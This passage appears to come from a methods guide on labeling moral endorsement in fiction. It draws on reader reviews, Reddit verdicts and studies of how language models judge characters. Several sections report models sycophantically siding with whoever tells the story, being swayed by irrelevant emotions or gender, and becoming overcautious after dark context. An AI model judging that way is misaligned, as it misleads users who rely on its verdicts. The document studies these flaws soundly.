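A moral is still worth recording as evidence for the implied author's column, provided that the annotator checks separately whether each act is an example of what the moral recommends, what it warns against, or neither. Most acts will be neither, and the moral should then have no effect on the label. Several morals are better than one, but running the same model again is a poor way to get them, since two runs of GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer. Three human readers will usually give more variety.

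## Using reader reviews and community verdicts

Three readers can show that a story supports more than one moral, but not how a wider public judges the acts in it. For well-known books, some readers have already posted their opinions on Goodreads, a website where members rate and review books. Popular classics have tens of thousands of reviews there. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe something they did, and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong.

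Both sources record a community's judgment. Neither is evidence of what the living author thinks, since an author might disagree with every reviewer. Reviews bear on the implied author only when a reviewer makes a claim about the book's own attitude. If the Ana story had reviews, they might include these sentences:

| Sentence in a review | What it is | Use for labeling the forgery |
|---|---|---|
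| "Ana signs her boss's name and the neighbour gets out." | Plot statement | None |
| "Ana is the best character I've met all year." | Opinion of the writing | None |
| "Ana is a liar." | Opinion of a character | Weak evidence of the community's view |
| "She was right to sign it." | Verdict on an act | Community: endorsed |
| "The story thinks she got off lightly." | Claim about the story's attitude | Evidence for the implied author |

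A project that wants to use reviews therefore has five things to do:

1. Collect the reviews, with the date and star rating of each.
2. Separate plot statements from opinions.
3. Tie each opinion to the book, a character or an act.
4. Group the opinions that mean the same thing.
5. Count the reviewers in each group, and report the spread as well as the average.

### From "Bilbo is" to an impression

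In *Modelling social readers* (2021), Holur, Shahsavari and colleagues automated much of this for five novels with more than 500,000 Goodreads ratings each. After removing spam, non-English reviews and very short posts, they had 2,482 reviews of *Animal Farm* and 2,893 to 2,956 each of *Frankenstein*, *The Hobbit*, *Of Mice and Men* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

Their program breaks sentences into short statements. It puts statements like "Gandalf chooses Bilbo" into a network of who did what to whom. It puts statements that use a form of "to be" into a separate collection of opinions, so "Snowball was humble and a good leader" yields two descriptions of Snowball. To match statements to characters, the program compares how names are used across the reviews. "Bilbo" and "Baggins" both interact with Gandalf often and in similar ways, so it treats them as one person.

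The program then turns each description into an embedding with a version of BERT, and a clustering algorithm groups descriptions whose embeddings are close together. Descriptions that fit nowhere, such as "unbelievably lucky" for Bilbo, go into a group for noise. A last filter keeps the clusters in which a few distinctive words dominate. Holur and colleagues call each remaining cluster an *impression*. These are some of Bilbo's:

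| Phrases in the cluster | How the researchers read it |
|---|---|
| "reluctant", "not the type of hero", "less cute" | Unpleasant or boring |
| "likable", "clever", "such a great character" | Lovable, a hero |
| "a thief", "their designated burglar" | A thief |
| "a respectable hobbit", "a sensible Hobbit" | A member of his community |

They think the first two clusters come from readers who disagree about Bilbo, while "hero" and "thief" are two sides of him in the novel itself.

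The dwarves take Bilbo along as their burglar, so the phrase "their designated burglar" describes his job rather than judging him. Ten of the 30 phrases in the favorable cluster include the word "character". A reviewer who calls Bilbo "a fantastic lead character" is praising Tolkien's writing, and could say the same of a murderer. These clusters don't show whether readers think Bilbo was right to steal.

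The impressions of Victor Frankenstein are closer to moral judgments. One group of clusters has labels such as "brilliant scientist", "responsible" and "instinctively good". Another has "horrible person", "selfish brat" and "real monster", and a third is mostly neutral, with labels such as "young student". These short phrases are still ambiguous. "Responsible" could mean that Victor is conscientious or that he is to blame for the deaths his creature causes, and the program can't determine which without the rest of the sentence.

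The embeddings also introduce errors. When the researchers compared Victor with Atticus Finch, the lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the program scored "lawyer" and "responsible" as strongly opposed. They suspect this reflects prejudice in BERT, the reviewers, or both.

### Measuring how divided readers are

Holur and colleagues also wanted a number for how varied the impressions of a character are. Their program scores the similarity of every pair of the character's clusters, from −2 for opposites to 2 for the same meaning. It divides this range into 50 bins, smooths the counts and computes the *entropy*

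H = −Σ *P* × log *P*, summed over the bins

where *P* is the share of the scores that falls in each bin. If all the pairs are about equally similar, the entropy is low. It is higher when some clusters nearly match and others conflict.

The researchers connect Victor's result in *Frankenstein* to reviewers' debates about whether the scientist or his creature was the real monster. In *Animal Farm*, the pig Napoleon scored higher than the farmer Jones or the horse Boxer, although the three had about the same number of clusters.

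The researchers call this score a measure of complexity. They acknowledge that a high score can mean either that readers disagree about a character or that everyone recognizes the character's contradictory traits, and that characters who get more attention tend to score higher. The bigger problem for measuring disagreement is that every pair of clusters counts once, however many readers wrote the phrases in it. With the minimum of four clusters, there are also only six pairwise scores to spread over 50 bins.

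To measure how divided readers are, a project should instead apply the formula to the share of readers who give each verdict. Suppose 100 reviewers give a verdict on Ana's forgery. If 50 approve and 50 disapprove, the entropy is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms), the maximum for two answers. If 95 approve and 5 disapprove, it is about 0.29 bits. The cluster-based score could be the same in both cases, because approval and disapproval would each form a cluster.

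Holur and colleagues also report no human check of whether the impressions match what reviewers meant. Five people who had read the novels did check the program's ordering of plot events, and they accepted about 76 percent of the links for *The Hobbit* and 96 percent for *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

### From a character to an act

At the end of *Of Mice and Men*, George kills his friend Lennie. The program classifies "George kills Lennie" as plot. Among the impressions, one cluster includes "basically Lennie's protector" and another includes "very rude", "selfish" and "painfully lonely". A reader could agree with all of these and think George was either right or wrong to kill Lennie.

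The method misses such verdicts because people seldom phrase them as "George is". A reviewer might write "he did the only kind thing left" or "I can't forgive him for it". A project can search for mentions of the act near phrases such as "right to", "should have", "had no choice" and "forgive". Human readers should then label the results, since a reviewer who writes "had no choice" may be excusing the act without approving of it.

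Reviews will contain far fewer verdicts on acts than impressions of characters, and may contain none on minor acts. An act that reviewers don't mention should stay unlabeled in the community's column, because their silence may mean they approved, mildly disapproved, or forgot it.

### Who writes reviews, and why

When Holur and colleagues collected their data, *The Hobbit* had more than 2.5 million ratings but only 44,831 reviews. Fewer than 2 percent of raters could have written a review, and the researchers analyzed about one in fifteen of the reviews. People who write several paragraphs about a novel may well have stronger opinions than people who only rate it. The site's default order also favors reviews that already have many likes and comments, so a project that takes the first few hundred will mostly get opinions that were popular with other members.

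Some reviewers didn't choose the book, because assigning Goodreads reviews as homework was popular among high school teachers for a time. Holur and colleagues found some of these reviews less thoughtful. Teachers also tend to warn students against summarizing the plot, which may be one reason the reviews had so little information about the order of events. If a teacher has just taught a class that Victor Frankenstein is the real monster, thirty reviews repeating this are closer to one opinion than to thirty independent ones.

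Star ratings are much easier to collect than written opinions, but they combine a reader's view of the prose, the plot and the morals in one number. A reader who despises the narrator of *Lolita* can still give the novel five stars for its style, and a dull book can get two stars from someone who admires everything its hero does.

Readers can be divided over a book for reasons other than moral controversy, as Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) show in *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization*. They studied 7,939 English-language novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000, and classed 591 of them as canonical based on prizes, university syllabuses, an anthology and a series of classics. The canonical novels had the most divided ratings. One likely reason is that famous books, especially those assigned in school, reach people who would not otherwise have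 chosen them.

Difficult prose divides readers too. The spread of a novel's ratings correlated with how unpredictable the text was to a language model, at 0.26 among the canonical novels and 0.13 across all the novels. Both correlations are weak, and the stronger accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in rank. A project still can't assume that the remaining disagreement is moral.

A book's average rating also limits how divided its ratings can be, since a novel can't average 4.8 stars if many readers gave it one star. In a larger set of 809,297 books, Bizzoni and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between the average rating and the entropy of the ratings. Some of that correlation follows from this limit, so a project should compare a controversial book only with others that have a similar average.

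Coordinated rating campaigns can look like honest disagreement. Suppose 400 readers give a novel an average of 4 stars, and 100 people who object to its author then give it 1 star without reading it. The average falls to 3.4 and the ratings look split. A filter for spam and misplaced reviews, like the one Holur and colleagues used, may miss these posts because they are about the right book. Review dates are more useful, because if the low ratings arrive within a few days, the project can recompute its results without those days. It can also check whether the reviews mention any event in the plot, though someone who has only seen the film could pass that test.

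### Readers who side with the narrator

*Lolita* is a hard case because its narrator, Humbert Humbert, abuses a child and tells the story in his own favor. Salvia developed a way to study how Goodreads reviewers respond to him in a University of Padua thesis, *Character Identification with a Morally Controversial Protagonist*. *Identification* means temporarily losing self-awareness and taking on a character's perspective.

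Annotators marked evidence in the reviews that readers had identified with Humbert or refused to. Salvia adapted the annotation guidelines from questionnaires used to measure identification, and checked how well the annotators agreed. The thesis then examines whether the two kinds of review differ in grammar and emotional tone, and whether readers who identified with Humbert gave higher ratings.

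Adapting a tested questionnaire helps because it gives annotators specific signs to look for instead of a general feeling that a reviewer "liked" Humbert. But the experiment with the murderer's confession suggested that readers can identify with a character without approving of him. A reviewer who writes, "I caught myself hoping he'd get away with it, and felt sick," has both identified with Humbert and condemned him.

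Researchers studying endorsement should therefore add a second column for the reviewer's judgment of what Humbert does, and perhaps a third for the response the reviewer thinks the novel is meant to produce. The reviewer who felt sick may believe that Nabokov intended that reaction. That is a claim about the implied author, and it would count against the view that the book endorses its narrator. Tone can't replace these columns, since a favorable review may be full of words such as "vile" and "monster".

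### Forums that vote on an act

Reviewers are rarely asked whether an act was right, but that is the only question put to voters on r/AmItheAsshole. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 first-person anecdotes from the forum, with 626,714 votes. In one anecdote, the writer says "Sorry, not interested" to a door-to-door salesperson and shuts the door before the visitor can speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters sided with the writer.

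The votes in one part of the dataset break down as follows:

| Who is in the wrong | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---|
| The writer | 29.8 |
| The other person | 54.4 |
| Everyone | 4.8 |
| Nobody | 8.9 |
| The voter needs more information | 2.1 |

About 63 percent of votes cleared the writer (the second and fourth rows combined). *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) counted 1,260,818 verdicts from a longer period and found a share of 64 percent. The majority baseline for individual votes is therefore almost two-thirds.

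Lourie and colleagues chose real anecdotes over fiction because published stories give a distorted picture of the situations people meet. The forum is therefore a good source on everyday norms, such as those about weddings and roommates, but a poor one on murder or treason. A verdict of "not in the wrong" also isn't equivalent to the label "endorsed", because it covers both acts that people admire and acts that they merely tolerate.

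The votes also don't always apply to a single act. The researchers extracted a short description of the act, such as "not offering to pick up my friend", from 94.4 percent of the titles, but voters judge the writer's conduct in the whole anecdote. They might condemn this writer for a cruel text message mentioned later in the anecdote and not mind that the writer didn't offer a lift. Writers also word the titles themselves, and may make their conduct sound better than a neutral description would.

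Writers sometimes edit their posts after reading the comments, so Lourie and colleagues used the original text, which a bot on the forum preserves. They also counted all the votes, which are more informative than the forum's official verdict. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) explains that this verdict comes from the highest-scoring comment 18 hours after the post.

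Half the anecdotes have eight votes or fewer. If six of eight voters clear the writer, the share of the whole community that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 97 percent. Lourie and colleagues point out a related ambiguity in a program's prediction of 0.5. It can mean that voters are likely to split evenly, or that they are likely to agree but either verdict is equally probable. The researchers trained their models to predict a range of possible splits, which distinguishes the two cases.

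### Voters influence one another

Even eight votes may not be independent, because people can read earlier comments before they post. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of seeing other people's verdicts. They gave 2,159 participants two dilemmas each from the forum and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. Some participants then saw what share of the forum had agreed with them, but no arguments, and everyone answered again.

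After seeing the split, participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of their answers, compared with 5.3 percent for people who did an unrelated task instead. Seeing the split also made other participants more confident. Most answers didn't weaken, but these participants had committed to a verdict before they saw anyone else's. People on the forum often haven't, so other people's verdicts could influence them more. A project can reduce this influence by using the earliest comments, or by showing the anecdotes to its own readers without the votes.

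Voters also favor people like themselves. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, studied 126,716 comments by people whose age and gender they inferred from earlier posts. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a writer of their own gender. The gap was 5.4 points when the commenter and writer shared a gender and the other person in the conflict did not. Commenters also sided slightly more with writers close to their own age.

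Women wrote 81 percent of these comments, so men and women who post will both hear mostly from women. A same-gender effect of 3.18 points would therefore give women an advantage of about 2 points overall. Earlier studies disagreed about whether there is any such bias. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found that voters were more likely to blame self-described men. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* compared posts that were otherwise alike, to account for men and women reporting different conflicts, and found no gender bias. An advantage of 2 points is small enough that either study could have been roughly right about the forum as a whole. The bias matters more for a project that uses a few votes from an unusual group of voters.

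### Hearing one side

Every anecdote on the forum comes from one party to the conflict. The salesperson never gets to explain the visit, and readers know the friend's objection only from the writer's account. This may partly explain why almost two-thirds of votes clear the writer. But people may also post mainly when they expect support, or when they were in the right, and the vote totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

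The effect is easy to test by retelling a story from another person's side. Ana might post that she signed her employer's name to get a wrongly jailed neighbour out. Her employer might post that a trusted clerk forged the signature and kept quiet about it for months. Both accounts are accurate. If 70 percent of readers clear Ana after reading her version and 40 percent after reading her employer's, the 30-point difference comes from who is telling the story.

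The same test suits novels with a first-person narrator, because their readers are in much the same position as the forum's voters. A project that uses forum verdicts to label acts in third-person fiction should expect those verdicts to be more lenient toward the person who acted.

### Predicting a response when there are no reviews

Most stories have no reviews, and nobody has voted on Ana's behavior. In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts how readers would respond to a story on ten dimensions. Three concern the writer: the overall goal, the reason for telling the story, and how the writer felt while telling it. The other seven are what readers would infer about causes, what they would expect to happen next, how they would judge the characters, what moral they would draw, whether they would agree with the writer's opinion, how they would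 feel about the events, and how they would feel about the style.

The researchers gave GPT-4o a story, a summary of the conversation around it and a description of the online community. GPT-4o then completed templates that begin "Many readers from this subreddit would". To describe how readers would judge a character, it had to choose "positively", "negatively" or "neutrally". The researchers trained a much smaller model, based on Llama 3.1, to imitate these answers, and a second one to sort them into categories. They applied the system to 6,140 stories from Reddit. These are short personal accounts, so the system's performance on fiction is unknown.

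American adults rated samples of the predictions on a four-point scale. After the researchers removed careless raters, 278 people had rated GPT-4o's predictions and 104 had rated the smaller model's. They judged the prediction plausible in at least 94 percent of the ratings, and somewhat or very likely in at least 78 percent.

"Plausible" is a low standard here, since one of the three plausible answers was "plausible but somewhat unlikely". Roughly one rating in six makes up the difference between the two figures. The 78 percent is the better guide, but it doesn't measure accuracy either. The raters, who weren't members of the communities, read a description of each community and imagined how its members would react. Nobody compared the predictions with the members' actual reactions.

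The predictions "many readers would judge Ana positively" and "many readers would judge Ana negatively" are probably both true, because "many" could mean 40 percent. A correct answer to the community question therefore has to state what share of readers would make each judgment.

In one story, somebody drilled holes in a playground slide to stop water collecting on it, and the town closed the park and paid for a new slide. Readers seemed to disagree about whether the drilling was justified and whether the town had overreacted, but the model predicted that they would side against the town. Mire and colleagues list this as a recurring type of error, in which the model predicts consensus on a contested issue. They also expect the system to do worse in polarized communities.

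The model that sorts the predictions has an F-score of 99 percent for judgments of characters, which could easily mislead a practitioner. The sentence it receives already contains the word "positively" or "negatively", so the score shows only that the model can recognize the word.

A project can test such predictions on stories that do have reviews. It would hide the reviews from the system, ask it what share of readers approve of each act, and compare the answers with the shares among real reviewers. Less famous books are better for this, since a model may have been trained on reviews of *The Hobbit*.

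## Asking a language model to judge story characters

Most stories have no reviews, so people who want a judgment about a character now usually give the story to a language model and ask. This works fairly well on simple cases. GPT-4, for example, agreed with graduate students on 43 of 50 acts from film plots. But models have overrated the moral significance of folktale characters' actions and have done poorly at spotting unreliable narrators.

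The wording of the question affects what a model's answer can show about a story. Suppose someone asks "Was this wrong?" about Ana's forgery, and the model answers "Yes, although she meant well." The answer could be based on the law, what most people think, the narrator's closing reproach, or moral views the model learned in training. Only the reproach is evidence of whether the story endorses the forgery, and the answer doesn't show whether the model relied on it.

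### Four questions instead of one

A better prompt gives each judgment its own question:

> Read the whole story before you answer, and treat each question separately. Before each answer, quote the words in the story that support it.
>
> 1. What did Ana do with her employer's name, and why? Use neutral words.
> 2. Does the narrator judge this act? If so, does the narrator present it as right, wrong or an open question? Leave out characters' opinions.
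> 3. Does the story as a whole judge the act, taking the events, wording and choice of narrator together? If so, does it present the act as right, wrong or an open question? Also quote the strongest evidence against your answer.
> 4. Regardless of the story's attitude, do you think the act is right, wrong or arguable? Quote the facts that decided your view.
>
> If no words in the story support a judgment in question 2 or 3, answer "not addressed".

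A careful reader might answer like this:

| Question | Answer | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana did | She signed her employer's name without permission, to free a neighbour jailed by mistake | "forges her employer's signature" |
| The narrator | Wrong, mildly (unsure) | "better than she has a right to" |
| The whole story | An open question | "The neighbour comes home", against the same reproach |
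| Own view | Arguable | "jailed by mistake" |

The quotations make the answers easier to check. A text search will show whether the quoted words are in the story, which catches invented evidence. People still need to read a sample of the answers, because a genuine quotation can be irrelevant. For example, "The neighbour comes home" is in the story but doesn't show what the narrator thinks of forgery.

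The fourth question asks for the model's own opinion, which makes that opinion less likely to end up in the other answers. It also helps a project test whether this still happens. Suppose human readers label 100 stories, and in 30 of them the story's attitude conflicts with ordinary morality, as in Sade's *Juliette*. A model that ignores the story and gives its own opinion every time could still be right about the other 70, so a project should score the 30 conflicting stories separately.

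Published scores don't establish how well a model answers the second question. Hamilton and colleagues found almost no benchmarks for narrative style, the category in which they place a narrator's evaluative language. Much more evidence exists on how models judge conduct in short accounts, most of it from the forum r/AmItheAsshole.

### The same dilemma, asked differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how stable such judgments are. They gave 2,939 dilemmas from the forum to four models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The researchers then changed the text or the prompt while trying to keep the conflict the same.

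| What changed | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the model answered again | 8 |
| One trivial detail or sentence | 8 |
| A persuasive cue, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 11 |
| The narration, retold in the first or third person without the forum's language | 24 |
| The order: explanation before verdict | 23 |
| The place of the instructions: moved to the system message | 23 |
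| The instructions: removed, so that the model saw only the dilemma | 55 |

Trivial edits made no more difference than repeating the same question, which is reassuring. The other changes are more worrying, since asking for the explanation first adds no facts about the dilemma.

The last three figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary collection, because they come from 100 dilemmas that the researchers chose so that each kind of verdict was equally common. Verdicts that blamed the other person changed much less often than verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, and they made up more than half of the full collection. The 55 percent also includes sorting errors. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, which another model sorted into the five verdicts. Two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66 percent of the time.

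The models blamed the narrator alone less often without the usual instructions, in 9 percent of cases rather than 38 percent, and in many other cases they gave no verdict. In open conversation these models mostly offered support and practical advice, and they acted as judges when the prompt told them to, so a project can't treat either response as the model's real opinion.

Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19 percent of their verdicts when the prompt changed.

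Anyone who labels stories with a model should publish the exact prompt and try at least two versions of it. If an act's label changes between versions, a person should read that story. Asking the same question several times also helps, because the verdicts that varied from run to run were more likely to change when the researchers altered the text.

### Siding with the person who tells the story

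A model that judges a forum post may accept the writer's account. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on posts whose top comment blamed the writer. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42 percent of these cases, with a range from 18 to 65 percent. In one of these posts, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

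A figure like this can have two causes, which need different remedies. The model may be biased toward the narrator, or it may be lenient toward everyone.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, separated them by giving models the same conflict twice, once in the writer's words and once as a neutral third-person account. Their score is

score = (share of cases with more blame in the third-person version) + ½ × (share with equal blame)

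A score of 0.5 means that the writer gains nothing on average by telling the story. The net advantage is twice the score's distance from 0.5, so a score of 0.56 means that the share of cases in which the writer was judged more leniently is 12 percentage points higher than the share in which the writer was judged more harshly.

Three models released in 2026 (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) scored between 0.47 and 0.50. On this measure they didn't favor the narrator, and some judged people who told their own story slightly more harshly. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, scored 0.56.

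Llama 4 Scout was in both studies, so the difference between their results does not show that the bias fell from 42 percent to nothing in a year. The model must have cleared at least 18 percent of the blamed writers in the first study, yet its advantage for narrators in the second was only 12 points. Part of what Cheng and colleagues measured was probably general leniency, or honest disagreement with the top comment. Isley and colleagues found such disagreement among their participants, 27 percent of whose ratings did not blame the writer even where the top comment and a model both did.

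A score of 0.5 also doesn't show that verdicts are stable. If the third-person version led to more blame in 15 percent of cases and less blame in another 15 percent, the score would be 0.5 even though 30 percent of the verdicts had changed. The result can therefore be consistent with the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, in which 24 percent of verdicts changed when the stories were retold. Older models and different instructions may also account for some of those changes.

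Asking a model to be receptive can bring the bias back. When Isley and colleagues told models to engage more receptively with the writer's point of view, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The increase almost disappeared when the models first reached a judgment and then rewrote it in a more receptive style. A prompt for judging characters should therefore not ask for warmth or tact. If readers will see the explanation, a second step can soften it after the model has chosen a label.

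In another test, at least one 2026 model was still very inconsistent. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave models each side's version of 1,000 conflicts separately and let them answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "not at fault" for both sides in 82.3 percent of the conflicts when used through the programming interface for developers, and in 43 percent when used through the public chat site.

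Some of those double acquittals may be reasonable, because the allowed answers included no other way to indicate that nobody was at fault. But that can't explain the gap between 43 and 82 percent, since the conflicts and the allowed answers were the same. A researcher who tests a prompt on a chat site and then runs it on 5,000 stories through the programming interface may get very different judgments.

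This matters most for first-person fiction. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports that a model adopted the teller's account in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones. Chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence. A project can get better evidence by retelling a sample of its own stories in the third person. For *Lolita*, the retelling would describe what Humbert does but leave out his excuses. The model's own judgment of those acts should stay the same, but its answer about the narrator should change because that answer depends on the excuses.

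### Choosing a fable's moral

*MORABLES* tests whether a model can tell what lesson a story teaches, whereas tests based on forum posts measure the model's opinion of conduct. The benchmark contains 709 fables and short tales, mostly Western, each with five possible morals. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone out of a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward. The wolf replies that she should be grateful to have got her head out of his mouth safely. The correct moral is that nobody should expect a reward for serving the wicked.

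Each fable comes with four tempting but wrong morals. Two are taken from other fables, with similar characters where possible. GPT-4o wrote the other two, one from a list of the characters' traits and one from only the opening of the story. A harder version of the test replaces the right moral with "none of the other options".

| Model | Right moral among the choices (% correct) | "None of the other options" is right (% correct) |
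|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 | 17 |
| Guessing | 20 | 20 |

Model size made a large difference. Mistral 7B, the smallest model in the table, was only slightly better than guessing, so it would be worth testing a very small model before using it to save money. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

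The most common mistake, choosing the moral based on the story's opening, accounted for about half of GPT-4o's errors. A model that judged the Ana story this way would identify a kind woman helping a neighbour but miss the reproach.

The last column matters more for endorsement, because most acts in most stories should get the label "not addressed", and these models strongly avoided the equivalent answer. In 21 percent of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly picked a moral over "none", it had called that same moral false in a separate true-or-false test. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure was 38 percent. This is why the prompt for Ana starts with the question of whether the narrator judges the act at all. A project should also include stories in which the narrator clearly doesn't judge the act, and count how often the model invents a judgment.

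In the true-or-false test, GPT-4o was right 81 percent of the time, but four out of five of the morals were false, so always answering "false" would have scored 80 percent. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, calculated from the published precision and recall, is about 0.59, so it did distinguish true morals from false ones. But it accepted too many false morals, and only 52 percent of the morals it accepted were true.

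Because models have almost certainly seen many of these fables and their morals in training, the researchers altered them. In one altered version, a volcano instead of a mountain groans in labor and gives birth to a rat instead of a mouse. Swapping characters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84 to 82 percent. Adding an empty sentence such as "A fact is a fact" at both the beginning and the end lowered it to 76 percent, and combining all the changes lowered it to 72 percent.

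*MORABLES* interprets these drops as a possible sign of memorization. The results with empty sentences suggest another explanation. GPT-4o chose a moral that matched one of the added sentences in about 8 percent of cases, which accounts for nearly the whole drop. It seems to have treated a general remark at the start or end of a story as the story's lesson. Fables often state their lesson there, but this habit would mislead a model whenever a novel opens or closes with a remark that the rest of the book undercuts. The character swaps don't rule out memorization, because a fable is easy to recognize from its plot. A clean test would need stories that no model has seen.

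Where a fable's moral reflected outdated values, the researchers used an updated moral that fit the story as the correct answer. That makes sense for a reading test, but a model could lose a point for correctly reporting what such a fable endorses.

### Details that shouldn't matter, and one that should

A model that judges an act should ignore irrelevant details. Researchers can test this by changing one detail at a time, much as one can change only the ending of the Ana story.

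In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to 4,678 short descriptions of debatable conduct. "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and began with "Feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

| Who rated the situations | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion |
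|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people, on 100 of the situations | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The two small models were easy to sway. In a separate set of claims about what people deserve, added emotions led Llama-3.1-8B to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20 percent of cases, compared with no more than 4 percent for the larger, newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average changes for GPT-5.1 were about the same size as those for the human raters, although people rated acts with negative emotions as slightly more acceptable, not less.

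Some of the emotions that Saim and Jiang treat as irrelevant to the act are relevant. One of their templates begins "Out of anger", which gives a motive, and people reasonably judge motives. Remorse raised the models' ratings and relief lowered them, perhaps because remorse suggests that the person knows they did wrong. The human comparison is also weak because it included only four people, and negative emotions led one of them to raise their ratings by 0.85 points and another to lower theirs by 0.26.

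*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text to forum posts about moral dilemmas. Negative text raised or lowered the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to "not at fault" by an average of 12 percentage points, while neutral text changed it by less than 3. Gloomy scenery in a novel could plausibly affect a model's judgment of a character in the same way.

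A character's gender also affects how models assign blame. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, rewrote 11,270 forum conflicts so that each person appeared as a man and as a woman, then asked four models who was at fault. In one post, the writer refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to pay for itself. When the writer was a man, all four models cleared him if he had a boyfriend, but three blamed him if he had a girlfriend.

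Changing the affected person from a man to a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model, with the largest increase in GPT-5 mini. Most verdicts were too one-sided for a change in the odds to reverse them. Across all the gender changes, 11 percent of GPT-5 mini's verdicts changed, and the changes that favored women outnumbered the rest by about 5 percent of all comparisons. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier dataset of parallel stories in which changing only the protagonist's gender also affected models' moral opinions. A project can test its own prompt by changing Ana to a man and, in a separate test, changing the neighbour's sex.

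A model's judgment can also stay the same when an important detail changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people think it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than for wrongly convicted ones. The paper tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and they rated the two campaigns about the same. Those models are old, but the example is very close to Ana's story. If "jailed by mistake" becomes "jailed for burglary", the justification for her forgery mostly disappears. A model that still calls her motive admirable is responding only to the fact that she is helping a neighbour.

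A model should reach the right verdict on a character for the right reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with two groups of people who read about a physician deciding what to disclose. The models' judgments of the physician's character resembled people's, but the motives they attributed to the physician did not. Asking only whether the physician was a good person would have missed this difference. The first question in the prompt is therefore about why Ana acted.

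### After a run of dark stories

A model often reads many stories in one session, and the earlier ones stay in its *context*, the text it takes into account when answering. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, tested whether dark stories affect a model's later moral judgments. They wrote 100 first-person accounts of killings, adapted from real cases, and 200 everyday stories of deception, violence, invasion of privacy and mistreatment of vulnerable people. Models read some of these and then answered standard multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios.

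After the stories about killings, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60 to 49 percent, and Mistral 7B's fell from 53 to 39 percent. The accuracy of a larger model, Nemotron-49B, barely changed. The everyday stories also lowered accuracy. Errors increased most on ambiguous questions and on questions about vulnerable people. First-person stories had a stronger effect than third-person versions of the same events.

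Yu and colleagues also report that the models failed in opposite ways. GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while others, including Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, became overcautious and condemned harmless everyday acts.

The study mainly compared dark stories with no stories, so some of the drop may come from putting a lot of unrelated text before the question, whatever its mood. The difference between first-person and third-person versions suggests that content matters too, but a control group with cheerful stories of the same length would have settled this. The study's list of tested models also omits some that appear in its results, such as Qwen-32B, so its comparisons between types of model need particular caution.

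A project can easily start a new conversation for every story, so that a murder in one can't affect the label of a theft in the next. This doesn't help within a single long novel, but there the project can ask for the model's own view of an act twice, once after the whole book and once from a neutral one-sentence description. If the first answer is much more lenient, the book has probably influenced the model. A good reason in the plot could have the same effect, so someone should read the model's explanation before calling the difference an error.

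### Whose values the model reads into a story

Readers can judge the same character in a fable differently. In "The Ant and the Grasshopper", a hard-working ant refuses to share food with a grasshopper. Wu and Piper point out that one reader may conclude that hard work pays off and another that people with plenty should share. The first reader would endorse the ant's refusal, and the second would condemn it.

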